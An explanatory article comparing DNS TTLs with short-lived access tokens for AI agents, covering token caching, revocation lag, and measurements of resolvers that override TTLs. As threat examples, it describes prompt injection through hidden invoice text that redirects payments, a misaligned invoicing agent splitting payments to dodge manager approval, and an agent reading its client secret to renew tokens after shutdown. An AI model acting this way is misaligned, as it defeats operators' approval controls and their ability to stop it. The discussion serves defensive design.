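# Short-lived credentials for AI agents: the comparison with DNS TTLs and the problem of caches that ignore expiry

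## How DNS caches, access tokens and agent permissions work

A short-lived credential is a piece of data that lets a program use a service for a limited time, often minutes or hours. Operators can give such credentials to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or paying a bill, and other software carries them out. If someone steals the credential or the agent starts to misbehave, the access ends when the credential expires, unless somebody renews it. In principle, a shorter lifetime leaves less time for harm.

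The Domain Name System (DNS) is the directory in which computers look up the network address behind a name such as example.com. Since the 1980s, each DNS record has carried a time to live (TTL), the number of seconds for which other servers may keep a copy of it. An administrator who wants old copies to disappear quickly sets a low TTL, but this works only if the servers holding the copies stop using them when the TTL expires. Access credentials have a similar weakness, because the machines that check them may also store earlier answers. The extent to which a short lifetime limits the harm an agent can do therefore depends on these stored answers and on who can get a new credential when the old one expires.

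### One DNS lookup

On the early internet, every machine downloaded the same file of names, HOSTS.TXT, from a single information centre, so there was no need for caches. This stopped being practical as the network grew. Mockapetris (1987) wrote in *Domain Names* that the traffic needed to distribute each new version grew with the square of the number of machines. The DNS spreads the data over many servers and relies on local copies for speed, but these can go stale. Mockapetris wanted the source of the data to decide how much staleness to accept in return for less traffic, which it does by setting the TTL.

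Suppose that at 12:00 a user types in the address of a shop's website. The browser passes the name to a stub resolver, a small program on the user's machine. The stub resolver can't do the whole lookup alone, so it sends the query to a larger server called the resolver, which is often run by the internet provider. The resolver looks up DNS records for users and keeps copies of the answers. If it has no copy of the shop's record, it queries a root server, at the top of the naming tree. The root server refers it to the servers for ".com", which refer it to the shop's authoritative server, where the shop's records are held. The authoritative server replies with the network address and a TTL of, say, 3,600 seconds. The resolver passes the address to the user and stores it.

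The TTL stays at 3,600 seconds on the authoritative server but counts down in the resolver's cache. *Domain Implementation and Specification* (Mockapetris, 1987) recommends that a cache store the time at which a record expires and convert it back into remaining seconds for each reply. A second user who asks at 12:20 therefore receives the same address with 2,400 seconds left. If another cache stores that reply, its copy also expires at 13:00. A chain of caches doesn't extend a record's lifetime, provided that every cache passes on the remaining time instead of restarting the count. After 13:00, the resolver should ignore its copy and query the authoritative server again.

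If the shop moves to a new address at 12:05, the authoritative server gives out the new one immediately, but users of this resolver keep getting the old one for another 55 minutes. The shop cannot withdraw the cached copy, but it could have shortened the wait by lowering the TTL well before the move, as Mockapetris advised.

The TTL is a maximum, so a resolver may drop a record sooner. Mockapetris suggested that resolvers reduce excessively long TTLs, such as those above a week, to a week. According to the RFC Editor's 2024 glossary of DNS terms, some servers ignore the TTL on some records, for instance when it is very short, despite the advice in the original specification. A lifetime override occurs when a cache uses a record, a token or a stored decision about a token beyond the lifetime that the authority set.

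### Access tokens and how programs renew them

A person who wanted an outside program to fetch her photos once had to give it her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The program had to store the password, typically in readable form, and it gained far more access than the job required. The owner could shut out one program only by changing the password, which shut out all the others. The OAuth 2.0 standard puts a separate server, which Hardt calls the authorization server (or issuer, for short), between the owner and the program. The owner logs in there and approves the request, and the server gives the program an access token, a string that stands for specific permissions and a specific lifetime. The program presents this token to the photo service, which never receives a password.

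*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) is a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity. It treats an AI agent that calls outside services as a client application, subject to the same access control principles as any other.

Bearer tokens are the most exposed kind of token. Jones and Hardt (2012), in a companion standard also titled *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define a bearer token as one that any possessor can use in any way that any other possessor can. The program puts the token in the header of its request, after the word "Bearer", and does not have to prove that it holds a secret key, so a copy works as well as the original. Jones and Hardt therefore advise against putting tokens in web addresses, which servers are likely to log.

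A service that receives a token has to check that it is genuine and still valid. One common way to allow this is for the issuer to write the permissions and the expiry (the time after which no one should accept the token) into the token itself and sign it. A widely used format for this is the JSON Web Token (JWT). The service verifies the signature, reads the expiry and answers the request without contacting the issuer. This is fast and works even while the issuer is offline, but the service doesn't learn about anything that has happened since the issuer signed the token.

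Alternatively, the token is a reference that nobody can guess and that the service must look up with the issuer. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, set out a standard form for this exchange. The service sends the token, and the issuer returns a record with one compulsory field, "active", which is true or false. True generally means that this issuer created the token, it is within its period of validity and nobody has withdrawn it. The record may also give the expiry, the permissions and the program that obtained the token. Richer recommends that the issuer return only "false" for an inactive token, without explaining why. A service can look up a signed token in the same way, so an operator can combine the two methods.

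South points out that an agent's long-running task may outlast its first access token. The agent then needs renewal, which means getting a new token to replace one that is about to expire. OAuth offers two main ways to do this. In the first, the issuer supplies a refresh token along with the access token. The program uses the access token until it expires, then sends the refresh token to the issuer and receives a new access token, perhaps with a new refresh token as well. The refresh token never goes to the service, so a leak there cannot expose it. The issuer also binds the refresh token to the program that received it, and a program that can keep a secret must authenticate itself before the issuer will accept the token. This protection is weaker for software on a user's own device, where Hardt assumes that others can extract any built-in secret.

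The second route suits an agent that works with no user present. The agent exchanges its own identifier and secret, called client credentials, for an access token. It can renew the token by repeating the exchange, so Hardt advises issuers not to supply a refresh token in this case. On both routes, the issuer handles every renewal and can refuse it.

### An invoicing agent's call through a gateway

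A language model produces text, so it cannot call a payments service directly. The software around it, called the runtime, gives it descriptions of the available tools. These tools are often thin wrappers around a service's existing interfaces. When the model writes a structured request to use a tool, the runtime executes it. Many tools are available through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between models and outside services. One count of public MCP repositories found 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026.

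That count appears in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026). They argue that the decision about whether an agent may do something should be made when it tries to use a tool. In their view, a broad credential granted at the start of a session is not enough, because the person who asked for the task, the model that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the call may all be separate. A tool gateway, which is a server between an agent and the services it uses, can make this decision for each call.

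The running example is a company's invoicing agent, which reads incoming invoices and makes 10 calls a second to a payments service. A call goes through these steps:

1. The runtime sends the agent's client credentials to the issuer and receives a bearer token that expires after 15 minutes. Shortly before the expiry it obtains another in the same way, for as long as the agent runs.
2. When the model asks for a payment, the runtime sends the call to the gateway with the token attached.
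3. The gateway looks the token up at the issuer. If the token is active, the gateway stores the answer "allowed" and reuses it for 10 minutes.
4. The gateway makes its own authenticated request to the payments service, and the service pays.

The stored answer in step 3 is a cached decision. Without it, the gateway would have to query the issuer for every payment, which would slow payments and make the issuer a bottleneck.

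Step 4 is the least settled in practice. South notes that MCP has not fully standardised how an MCP server, which can occupy the gateway's position, authenticates itself to the service behind it, and that operators often rely on custom arrangements. In the example, the payments service receives the gateway's credential, not the agent's, so only the gateway can enforce the 15-minute limit on the agent's token.

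### Expiry and revocation

The issuer sets a token's expiry when it creates the token, and no one has to act later for it to take effect. Any server with a clock and a record of the expiry can enforce it. Revocation is the issuer's withdrawal of a credential before it expires. Someone must decide to revoke the credential, and notice must then reach every server that would otherwise accept it. The revocation lag is the time during which servers still accept the revoked credential because the notice hasn't reached them.

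The lag depends on how the receiving server checks tokens. A service that verifies signed tokens by itself may keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. A gateway that checks every call with the issuer rejects the token almost at once. A gateway with a cache falls between the two. It may have stored "allowed" just before the issuer revoked the token, and it will let calls through until that stored decision expires. Richer describes this window and leaves its length to the designers of each system, who have to weigh the load on the issuer against the sensitivity of the service and the likelihood of a revocation. Highly sensitive systems can turn the cache off.

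Richer sets one firm limit, which is that a gateway must not keep the issuer's reply past the token's expiry if the reply includes it. The gateway in the example can store a reply for 10 minutes, but must drop it earlier if the token has less time than that remaining. A gateway that keeps the decision for the full 10 minutes regardless commits a lifetime override, much like a resolver that ignores a TTL. However, the expiry is an optional field in the reply, so a gateway may not receive one.

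An issuer can also refuse to grant the next token instead of revoking the current one. This requires no message to the gateway or the service, and access ends when the current token expires, so a short lifetime limits the delay. Hardt recommends a similar approach for recovering from a compromised program. The operator disables the program's account at the issuer or changes its secret, which is quicker than revoking a whole set of refresh tokens.

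### A thief, a hijacked agent and a misaligned agent

The exposure window is the time from the start of a compromise or misbehaviour until the last moment a harmful call can be accepted. Its length depends largely on who can renew the credential.

Suppose a thief finds the invoicing agent's access token in a log file. If it is a bearer token, nothing in it lets the gateway tell the thief's calls from the runtime's. The thief cannot renew the token, because renewal requires the client secret, which only the runtime has. When the token expires, the thief loses access until they steal another, even if nobody has noticed the theft. A thief who also takes the client secret can obtain new tokens until the operator changes the secret.

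A hijacked agent is a running agent that an outsider steers. The attacker might send the company an invoice with a line of hidden text that directs payments to another account, a technique known as prompt injection. If the model follows the text, the attacker gets paid without holding a credential. The runtime still holds the credential and renews it on schedule, because the issuer receives the correct secret from the correct program. Surapani and colleagues describe the attack as a way around authorization in which untrusted content borrows the user's authority. The token is genuine and unexpired, but nobody with the right to approve the payment did so. Expiry alone doesn't stop the attack. Somebody has to notice it and then revoke the token or have the issuer refuse the next one.

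A misaligned agent pursues aims its operator did not intend, without an outside attacker. The invoicing agent might, for example, split large payments so that each falls below the amount that requires a manager's approval, because that clears the queue faster. The runtime still holds and renews the token, and the issuer receives the same traffic as it would from a hijacked or healthy agent. But the operator has no hostile document to find and delete, and the behaviour may return when the same model is restarted.

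A hijacked or misaligned agent is harder to stop if the model can read the client secret. In the example it cannot, because the model writes requests and the runtime attaches the token. Some agents, however, can run commands on the machine where the runtime stores its secrets. Such an agent could read the client secret and request tokens itself, or send the secret to someone else. Shutting down the runtime would then not be enough to stop the renewals, and the operator would have to disable the agent's account at the issuer.

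## DNS TTLs and token expiry compared in the standards

### Lowering a TTL before a planned move

Mockapetris thought a typical machine's address record should have a TTL of several days, since frequent lookups used a lot of resources. A long TTL becomes a nuisance when the address is about to change, so for changes that an administrator can foresee, he suggested reducing the TTL beforehand and restoring it afterwards. The reduction has to come well before the change, because a resolver doesn't receive the lower TTL until its existing copy expires and it queries again.

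Suppose the shop's record has a TTL of 86,400 seconds (24 hours), which a University of Wisconsin–Madison guide describes as an older common value. The shop will move to a new address at noon on Wednesday.

- **Tuesday, 11:59.** A resolver fetches the record and may keep it until 11:59 on Wednesday.
- **Tuesday, 12:00.** The administrator lowers the TTL to 300 seconds and leaves the address alone. Any resolver that fetches the record from now on may keep it for five minutes.
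- **Wednesday, 12:00.** The last copies with the 24-hour TTL have expired. The administrator changes the address.
- **Wednesday, 12:05.** A resolver that fetched the old address just before noon has now dropped it. Once the new address has proved reliable, the administrator puts the TTL back to 86,400.

If an administrator lowers a record's TTL from *T* to *s* and changes the address after a further time *L*, a resolver that obeys the TTL can serve the old address for at most max(*T* − *L*, *s*) after the change. When the TTL is lowered from 24 hours to five minutes, this maximum is five minutes if the TTL was lowered 24 hours before the change, 18 hours if it was lowered six hours before, and 24 hours if it was lowered at the same time.

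The calculation assumes that all of the shop's authoritative servers switch at once. In practice a domain has at least two, and some copy their data periodically from a master. The 24 hours should therefore start when the last server has the lower TTL, and the five minutes should start when the last server has the new address. The calculation also assumes that resolvers discard records when the TTL expires, but measurements have found some that keep them longer.

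A resolver with a steady stream of users fetches the record about once a day under the long TTL and 288 times a day under the short one. This is a good reason to raise the TTL again after the move.

### Tokens need short lifetimes before anything goes wrong

The same arithmetic applies to tokens. If the operator shortens the lifetime of the invoicing agent's tokens from 24 hours to five minutes, signed tokens already issued keep their original expiry, so one issued a minute before the change remains valid for almost a day.

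A compromise comes without notice, so *L* is zero. The limit is then the token lifetime in force before the attack, and changing the setting afterwards does not shorten it. To limit a stolen token to five minutes, an operator must issue five-minute tokens all the time and handle the extra renewals, while a DNS administrator needs a short TTL only around a planned move.

Tokens that the gateway looks up at the issuer are more flexible. Richer lets the issuer define what counts as active, so the issuer can start returning "false" for a token that has hours left. But this is revocation, and it takes effect only when the gateway looks up the token again.

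Shortening token lifetimes in advance works for planned changes, such as retiring an agent or cutting its permissions. This is easier with tokens than with DNS records because a token expires at a fixed time, while a TTL is a duration that starts when a resolver fetches the record. If a company wants to retire its invoicing agent at 18:00 on Friday, the issuer can cap the expiry of the agent's tokens at that time. A token issued at 17:50 then lasts ten minutes instead of the usual 15. If tokens normally last 24 hours, the operator has to set the cap by 18:00 on Thursday. To achieve the same thing, an authoritative DNS server would have to steadily reduce the TTL it sends as the deadline approaches.

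Permissions can be reduced on the same schedule. The old tokens all expire at 18:00, and their replacements carry the lower payment limit.

Some permission changes are expected, but their timing can't be known in advance. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) describe a group of agents that plan a holiday. At first the agents' tokens allow them to hold flights and hotel rooms. When the user approves the plan, a coordinating agent revokes these tokens and issues others that allow payment. The user might approve after a minute or a week, so the coordinator cannot set the first tokens to expire at the right moment.

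### How the parts correspond

| Function | DNS | Token system |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the answer | Authoritative server | Issuer |
| What it gives out | A record that links a name to an address | A token that carries permissions |
| Time limit | TTL, counted from the fetch | Expiry, a fixed time |
| Stored copy | Record in a resolver's cache | Cached decision in a tool gateway |
| Who sets the copy's lifetime | The domain's administrator | Usually the gateway's operator, up to the token's expiry |
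| What happens at the end | The resolver asks again | The gateway asks again, or the runtime renews the token |
| Preparing for a planned change | Lower the TTL in advance | Cap the expiry at the time of the change |
| Early withdrawal | No recall of copies in resolvers | Revocation, sometimes with a notice to gateways |
| Authority unreachable | The resolver may use an expired record | The gateway refuses calls or keeps allowing them |

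No single part of a token system corresponds to the DNS record. The token resembles it in that the authority sets its lifetime, but the agent's runtime presents the token to the gateway. The cached decision is the stored copy that saves a request to the authority, as a cached DNS record does, but a different party sets its lifetime.

Mockapetris let the source of the data decide how to trade freshness against traffic, but Richer gives the issuer much less control. The standard fields in the issuer's reply include the token's expiry but not how long the gateway may keep the reply. In the running example, the gateway's operator chose ten minutes, and the issuer's administrator may not know this.

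### Signed expiries and rewritten TTLs

*Clarifications to the DNS Specification* (Elz and Bush, 1997) confirms that a TTL is a maximum, and nothing in it permits a resolver to lengthen one. However, the TTL in an ordinary DNS reply is unprotected. A resolver can reduce its lookups by changing a TTL from 300 seconds to 3,600 before passing the record on, and the user's machine has no original value to compare it with.

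The expiry in a signed token is harder to tamper with than a DNS TTL. If a thief or a gateway changes it, the signature no longer matches, and any service that verifies the signature will reject the token. The service that would suffer from a bad payment can check the expiry itself, without relying on the machines in between, but it needs an accurate clock. If its clock is five minutes slow, it will accept every token for five minutes too long. This error can't arise with a TTL, which is measured in elapsed seconds.

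This difference applies to fewer agents than one might hope. In the running example, the payments service receives only the gateway's credential, so it has to trust that the gateway checked the agent's token. The gateway is then much like a resolver, and the signature on the agent's token doesn't prevent the gateway from reusing an old decision.

A domain can also sign its DNS records, using an extension called DNSSEC, and each signature has a period of validity. Lawrence, Kumari and Sood warn in *Serving Stale Data to Improve DNS Resiliency* that a resolver handing out old records may cause validation failures because the signatures have expired. The validity period is separate from the TTL, so a cached copy can be past its TTL and still pass the signature check.

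### A fresh answer or an automatic renewal

When a shop's cached DNS record expires, the resolver queries again and gets the new address. When an invoicing agent's token expires, the runtime requests another and gets one with the same permissions. Expiry therefore seems to correct errors in DNS but prolong errors in an agent's permissions.

Both authorities, however, return whatever their operators last entered. The shop's administrator had already entered the new address, but nobody has yet told the issuer about the hijacking. Once the operator disables the agent's account, expiry will take the outdated token out of use, as it did the old address.

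Renewal can involve a second, longer-lived credential, a complication that DNS lacks. A 15-minute access token may rest on a refresh token that lasts for months. Watson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, proposes new fields for the issuer to state when the refresh token expires and when the user's authorization does. The proposal is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the DNS and OAuth standards. An end date on the authorization would eventually stop a hijacked agent that nobody had noticed, though perhaps only after weeks. The invoicing agent has no refresh token, so its equivalent would be an end date on its client secret.

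The OAuth standards put more weight on stopping renewal than on revoking access tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. If an issuer doesn't support revoking access tokens, the current one keeps working until it expires, even after the refresh token is revoked.

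### Misdirection and abuse

A user with a stale address reaches the shop's old server, where the page may fail to load or show last week's prices. The shop can avoid this by running both servers until the old copies of the address expire. An operator who has just discovered a hijacked agent can't safely leave the old permission in place, because the agent can use it to do more damage.

Mockapetris assumed that access to information mattered more than instant updates or guaranteed consistency. When an update was unavailable, systems usually relied on the old information and kept trying to get the update. That rule is sensible for a directory of addresses that rarely change, but poor for a permission to pay bills, because wrongly allowing a payment can cost far more than wrongly refusing one.

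Stale DNS records can also cause harm. Once the shop gives up its old address, a hosting company may assign it to somebody else, who then receives the shop's visitors. Lawrence and colleagues cite research that used such abandoned addresses to show how an attacker could fraudulently obtain a website certificate for the name. They also note that criminals have used caches to keep records available after the authoritative servers were gone. A healthy agent that keeps a revoked permission for ten minutes, on the other hand, may never use it. The risks of the two systems therefore differ in degree, but the difference is large for agents that can spend money or delete data.

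### Revocation lag and lifetime override

A revoked token can keep working because of either revocation lag or lifetime override, which need different fixes. Revocation lag occurs even if every server obeys the authority's time limits, whereas lifetime override occurs when a server exceeds one of those limits.

Suppose the issuer grants the invoicing agent a token at 12:00 that expires at 12:15. The gateway looks it up at 12:08 and stores "allowed" for ten minutes. The operator revokes the token at 12:09, but the gateway doesn't check again, so it keeps accepting calls. Until 12:15 this is revocation lag, and the gateway hasn't broken any rule. If it keeps using the stored decision until 12:18, the last three minutes are a lifetime override.

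A shorter cache time reduces the lag, and a shorter token lifetime can also reduce it. Neither change helps if the gateway ignores the limit that was shortened, in which case the operator needs to fix or replace the gateway's software.

**Cached introspection answers.** Richer's standard covers the example above, but its rule against caching a reply past its stated expiry was a late addition. Kent (2015) reviewed the draft for the IETF's security reviewers in June of that year, in *review of draft-ietf-oauth-introspection-09*, and remarked that the discussion of caching omitted a "simple, useful heuristic": if the reply contains an expiry, no one should cache it past that time. The standard published in October 2015 contains the rule. A library written from the earlier draft could have kept answers past their expiry without contradicting the text.

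The lag can grow if several servers each cache their own answers. For example, a tool server behind the gateway might also store "allowed" for ten minutes. If the gateway got its answer just before a revocation at 12:05, it keeps that answer until almost 12:15. If the tool server asks the gateway shortly before then, it receives "allowed" and keeps it until almost 12:25. Together, the two ten-minute caches create a lag of nearly 20 minutes, assuming the token itself lasts that long. DNS avoids this by passing on the remaining seconds with each record. If the gateway forwards only "allowed", the tool server can't tell how much longer the answer should be kept.

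**Propagation after revocation.** Lodderstedt and colleagues specify how a program notifies the issuer that it no longer needs a token. The program sends the token along with its own credentials, and the issuer invalidates the token immediately. They note that in practice some servers may learn of the revocation later than others, and ask implementers to keep the delay short. The program must not use the token after the issuer confirms the revocation, but a thief with a copy can ignore that rule and try the token at any server that hasn't yet received the update. The mechanism is mainly meant for users who log out or uninstall an application, and Lodderstedt and colleagues state that countermeasures against stolen tokens are generally outside its purpose.

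The gap is widest for signed tokens that a service checks by itself. Short-lived tokens were offered as the alternative when issuers had no standard way to alert such a service. Subramanian and Sengupta reach a similar conclusion for agents, calling revocation "extremely hard or even impossible" if the receiver checks everything offline. One of their options is a token that lasts about five minutes, which the agent must keep refreshing.

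Another option is for each token to point to the one it derives from. In the holiday example, the flight agent's token would point to the coordinator's, and the coordinator's to the user's grant. If the user had revoked the grant, an airline that followed the chain would discover this and refuse the booking. The user could stop the whole group of agents by revoking a single token, but each level of delegation adds a check and slows the booking. Subramanian and Sengupta consider an online check worth the delay in most cases.

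Besides the issuer's reply, a gateway may cache decisions it makes by combining that reply with the company's own rules, such as that the invoicing agent may pay bills of up to €5,000. If it stores this decision under the agent's name instead of under the token, the decision can remain in the cache after the token expires, and even after a renewal fails. Richer's rule covers the issuer's reply but doesn't specify how long a gateway may keep decisions derived from it. The safe reading is that these decisions expire with the token. An operator can go further and limit them to, say, half of the token's lifetime.

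Some services check a token only when a program connects, then rely on a session of their own that can outlast the token. If the invoicing agent opens a connection at 12:00 and the service never checks again, the agent can still be sending payments at 17:00, even if its 15-minute token has expired and renewal has been refused. This is in effect a lifetime override, although the service's designers may consider the session a separate credential. The trade publication IT Brief UK reported that systems in which one organisation vouches for another's users had been unable to send security updates after login, so sessions could remain exposed for days or weeks while a user's role or device changed.

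### Sending notice of a revocation

The issuer can notify the gateway when something changes instead of waiting for it to ask again. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved final specifications for such messages. Tulshibagwale (2025) wrote in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!* that work on them took more than six years and involved tens of companies.

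Under the Shared Signals Framework, a transmitter and a receiver agree on which kinds of event to exchange, about whom and by what route. The transmitter then sends security event tokens, which report a change and don't grant access. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events, including "session revoked". The OpenID Foundation intends these events for "human or robotic users", so an agent can be the subject of one.

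In the running example, the issuer would be the transmitter and the gateway would be the receiver. When the operator revokes the agent's access at 12:09, the issuer sends an event and the gateway deletes its stored decision. If the message takes two seconds, the lag falls from six minutes to about two seconds. This works only if the gateway has subscribed to the right events and can match the subject of the message to the decision in its cache. If the message is lost, as revocation notices have been in tests, the gateway keeps using the stored decision until that decision or the token expires.

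The remaining work is on getting different companies' products to work together. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets out the minimum features for compliance, and a product doesn't have to support every use case in it. The profile isn't final. The working group agreed in September 2026 to change it and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

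A CAEP event also does not require the receiver to act. Parecki (2026) contrasts this with his proposal in *Global Token Revocation*, where the message is a command. A security tool or a company's login service sends the issuer a user's identifier, without needing to know which tokens exist. The issuer must then revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and make the user log in again before it grants new ones. It should also invalidate the user's access tokens, but Parecki accepts that this may be technically impossible when services check signed tokens without contacting the issuer.

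The issuer's success reply means only that revocation has started. Full revocation may take longer, particularly if the issuer stores tokens in several places. For security teams that need to know when it is complete, Parecki adds an optional confirmation in which the issuer sends back a CAEP "session revoked" event.

For agents, the proposal is better at preventing renewal than ending current access. The command goes to the issuer, so a gateway that has cached a decision keeps applying it unless the issuer also notifies the gateway. The design also assumes a user who can log in again, so it suits an agent that acts for an employee better than the invoicing agent, which has its own account and works alone. The IETF had not adopted Parecki's draft when it expired in August 2026, so the proposal has no official status.

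A powerful revocation command is risky because anyone who can send it can lock people out. Parecki recommends that the sender authenticate with a signed token valid for five minutes, and that the issuer reject any token it has seen before. He also wants to limit each sender's authority to its own users.

### When the authority is unreachable

When a record expires and no authoritative server answers, a resolver can either report a failure or use the old record. Lawrence and colleagues changed the definition of the TTL to permit using the old record. They argue that the data has usually not changed, so an outage at the authoritative servers need not become an outage for everyone who depends on them.

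Under the suggested method for serving expired DNS records, the resolver must first try to refresh the record. If it has no answer after 1.8 seconds, just before many users' machines would stop waiting, it may send the expired record and keep trying in the background. It gives the old record a new TTL of 30 seconds so that other caches query again soon. An authoritative reply that the name no longer exists replaces the old record, but a server error does not. The resolver discards the record one to three days after it expired. It never serves expired records that had a TTL of zero.

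The amended rule weakens the guarantee in the timeline above. Suppose the shop changes its address at noon on Wednesday and its authoritative servers fail at 12:01. A resolver that fetched the old address at 11:59 should drop it at 12:04. Under the amended rule, it may keep serving that address until the servers recover, possibly into Saturday. The standard allows this lifetime override, and there is a good practical case for it. Lawrence and colleagues say that the content delivery company Akamai has used the method since 2011 and that it prevented failures that would otherwise have become major incidents.

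A gateway faces a similar choice when it can't reach the issuer. Part of the DNS argument applies here too, because most tokens that were valid ten minutes ago are still valid now. If the gateway refuses every call, an outage at the issuer stops all the company's agents, including the healthy ones. But a mistake does more harm here than in DNS, and Richer's rule against keeping a reply past the token's expiry has no exception for outages.

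Deliberate outages are another reason not to copy the DNS rule. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could knock out the authoritative servers to keep old data in use. They give this little weight, since an attacker with that much power could probably do something worse. With a gateway, though, prolonged access may be all the attacker wants. A thief whose token the operator has just revoked could keep making payments for days by keeping the issuer offline. If the gateway also falls back on old decisions when the issuer is slow, the thief only needs to overload the issuer.

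An operator could still allow a limited fallback within Richer's rule. During an outage, the gateway might extend a 10-minute decision until the token expired and then refuse further calls. For the invoicing agent, this would raise the longest lag from 10 minutes to 15. The runtime couldn't renew the token while the issuer was down, so the agent would stop within 15 minutes of its last renewal. The operator might accept that extension for reading invoices but refuse it for payments.

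## Measurements of DNS resolvers that override the TTL

Researchers have measured the use of stale DNS records since at least 2004, and their figures range from 0.3% to 47%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted. The figures are not rates for token caches, because a gateway runs different software from a resolver and its operator has more to lose from a stale answer. In both cases, though, one party sets a time limit and other people's machines have to apply it.

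### Clients, connections and resolvers

Pang, Akella and colleagues (2004) analyzed access records from several busy websites and from Akamai, a content delivery network (CDN). A CDN keeps copies of websites on servers around the world and uses DNS to direct each user to a suitable one. If a user connects to an address after its TTL has expired, some cache has probably kept the record too long. By this measure, about 47% of clients and their resolvers, taken together, used expired records, mostly more than two hours after expiry. They concluded that DNS gave site owners only coarse control over their traffic.

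Waters (2006), a network operator, wrote in *DNS TTL adherence* that the result was greatly at odds with his own experience, and that he wouldn't trust a study that had not also monitored the authoritative servers. If one of those servers still gives out the old address after a change, a resolver that obeys every TTL will seem to have overridden the TTL.

Callahan, Allman and Rabinovich, in *On Modern DNS Behavior and Properties* (2013), monitored traffic from about 90 homes next to an American university for 14 months and matched each connection to the DNS answer that preceded it. In 13.7% of TCP connections, the record had already expired, by a median of 168 seconds. The two resolvers that handled 97% of the lookups don't seem to have been the cause, since both counted down the TTL correctly when the researchers tested them with their own records. The researchers suspected browsers, which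 "pin" a site's address and keep using it to defend against certain attacks by malicious websites. If so, the TTL was being overridden on the user's own machine, and a test of the resolvers alone would have missed it.

In *On Measuring the Client-Side DNS Infrastructure* (2013), Schomp, Callahan and colleagues probed open resolvers, which answer queries from anyone. Most of those they found appeared to be home devices, such as routers, that pass queries on to larger resolvers. Of the 2.4 million they examined closely, only 19% always reported the correct TTL.

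This is less serious than it sounds, because the errors went in both directions. When the TTL was a million seconds (over 11 days), 64% of all answers showed a lower one, which the standards permit. When it was 30 seconds, 90% of the devices and the caches behind them held the record no longer than they should have. The other 10% kept it too long, including 4% that kept it for more than 100 seconds. Some of the faults were bugs. About 7% of the devices returned a TTL that never counted down, and 1% returned one that counted down to zero and then counted up.

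Schomp and colleagues could also isolate the caches of 683,000 home devices, because these devices accepted forged answers. Roughly 40% of them kept the 30-second record past its TTL. Devices that accept forged answers are not a fair sample of all home routers, but the result suggests that cheap equipment near the user is a weak point.

Flavel, Mani and Maltz (2014), in *Re-evaluating the responsiveness of DNS-based network control*, reported that 90% of user requests moved to a new address within 60 seconds when the TTL was 20 seconds. After 15 minutes, 2% of users were still on the old address.

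Operators had noticed that resolvers in Amazon's cloud were cutting the TTL for ".nl", the Dutch national domain, from two days to 60 seconds. Moura (2017) looked for similar cases and, in *EC2 resolver changing TTL on DNS answers?*, told a mailing list of DNS operators that the increases he found were "more scary" than the reductions. He used RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices in homes and offices. Each of 9,119 devices looked up a different name with a TTL of 333 seconds, so none could receive an answer cached for another. According to the results RIPE Labs published, 275 of 6,587 resolvers (4.17%) raised the TTL and 130 (1.97%) lowered it.

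Moura counted both increases and decreases in TTL as violations. Stéphane Bortzmeyer, a DNS engineer, objected in the comments that a TTL is a maximum, so only increases break the protocol. Moura's test also reads only the TTL in the reply, so it can't show how long a resolver kept the record. It would miss a resolver that reported 333 seconds and then kept the record for an hour. Many of the offenders listed in SIDN Labs' *DNS TTL violations in the wild with Ripe Atlas* have private addresses of the kind that home routers use.

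| Study | What it counted | TTL | Share over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | Clients together with their resolvers | Varied | 47% |
| Callahan and colleagues | TCP connections | Varied | 13.7% |
| Schomp and colleagues | Open resolvers and the caches behind them | 30 seconds | 10% |
| Flavel and colleagues | Users, 15 minutes after a change | 20 seconds | 2% |
| RIPE Labs | Resolvers, by the TTL in their replies | 333 seconds | 4.17% |

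The 47% and 4% in the table measure different things, so they do not show a decline. A resolver may serve one household or a million customers, so 4% of resolvers could mean a large share of users or hardly any. A count of connections gives more weight to busy people and popular sites. The TTLs also differ, and a cache that keeps everything for five minutes exceeds a 20-second TTL but not a one-hour TTL. The 2004 figure covers every cache between the authoritative server and the user's program, while the 2017 figure is based on what resolvers reported.

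### A different address for each resolver

In *TTL Violation of DNS Resolvers in the Wild* (2023), Bhowmick, Ashiq and colleagues used BrightData to test internet providers' resolvers, which usually ignore queries from outside the provider's network. BrightData is a commercial service that routes web requests through the home devices of people who agree to this in exchange for a free VPN. Each device, called an exit node, can look up names through its own resolver.

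The obvious experiment is to send a node to a test site, change the site's address once the TTL has expired, and send the node back. But one lookup can pass through several resolvers, and the researchers couldn't see which one's answer the node had used. They solved this by giving every resolver a different answer:

1. An exit node requests a page at a name that nobody has used before. One or more resolvers query the researchers' authoritative server on its behalf.
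2. The server gives each resolver a different address and records which resolver received which. Eight addresses were enough for nearly all requests.
3. The node connects to one of the addresses. This identifies the resolver whose answer it used.
4. The researchers withdraw the records and wait for the TTL to run out.
5. They point the name to a new address that no resolver has received, and send the same node to the page again. If it connects to the old address, some cache has kept the record too long.

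An exit node may visit an old address after the TTL expires because its own software stored the address, even if the resolver honored the TTL. Bhowmick and colleagues therefore kept only resolvers that they had observed through at least five exit nodes. They classed a resolver as extending the TTL if all of its nodes went back to the old address.

| TTL | Resolvers tested | Resolvers that extended it | Share |
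|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 4,482 | 14 | 0.31% |
| 30 minutes | 5,094 | 129 | 2.53% |
| 15 minutes | 5,598 | 161 | 2.87% |
| 5 minutes | 6,518 | 414 | 6.35% |
| 1 minute | 8,524 | 745 | 8.74% |

The totals come from Bhowmick's master's thesis on the same data, *Measuring and Understanding TTL Violations in DNS Resolvers* (2023). The conference paper gives 6.53% for the five-minute setting, but 414 out of 6,518 is 6.35%, so two digits were probably swapped.

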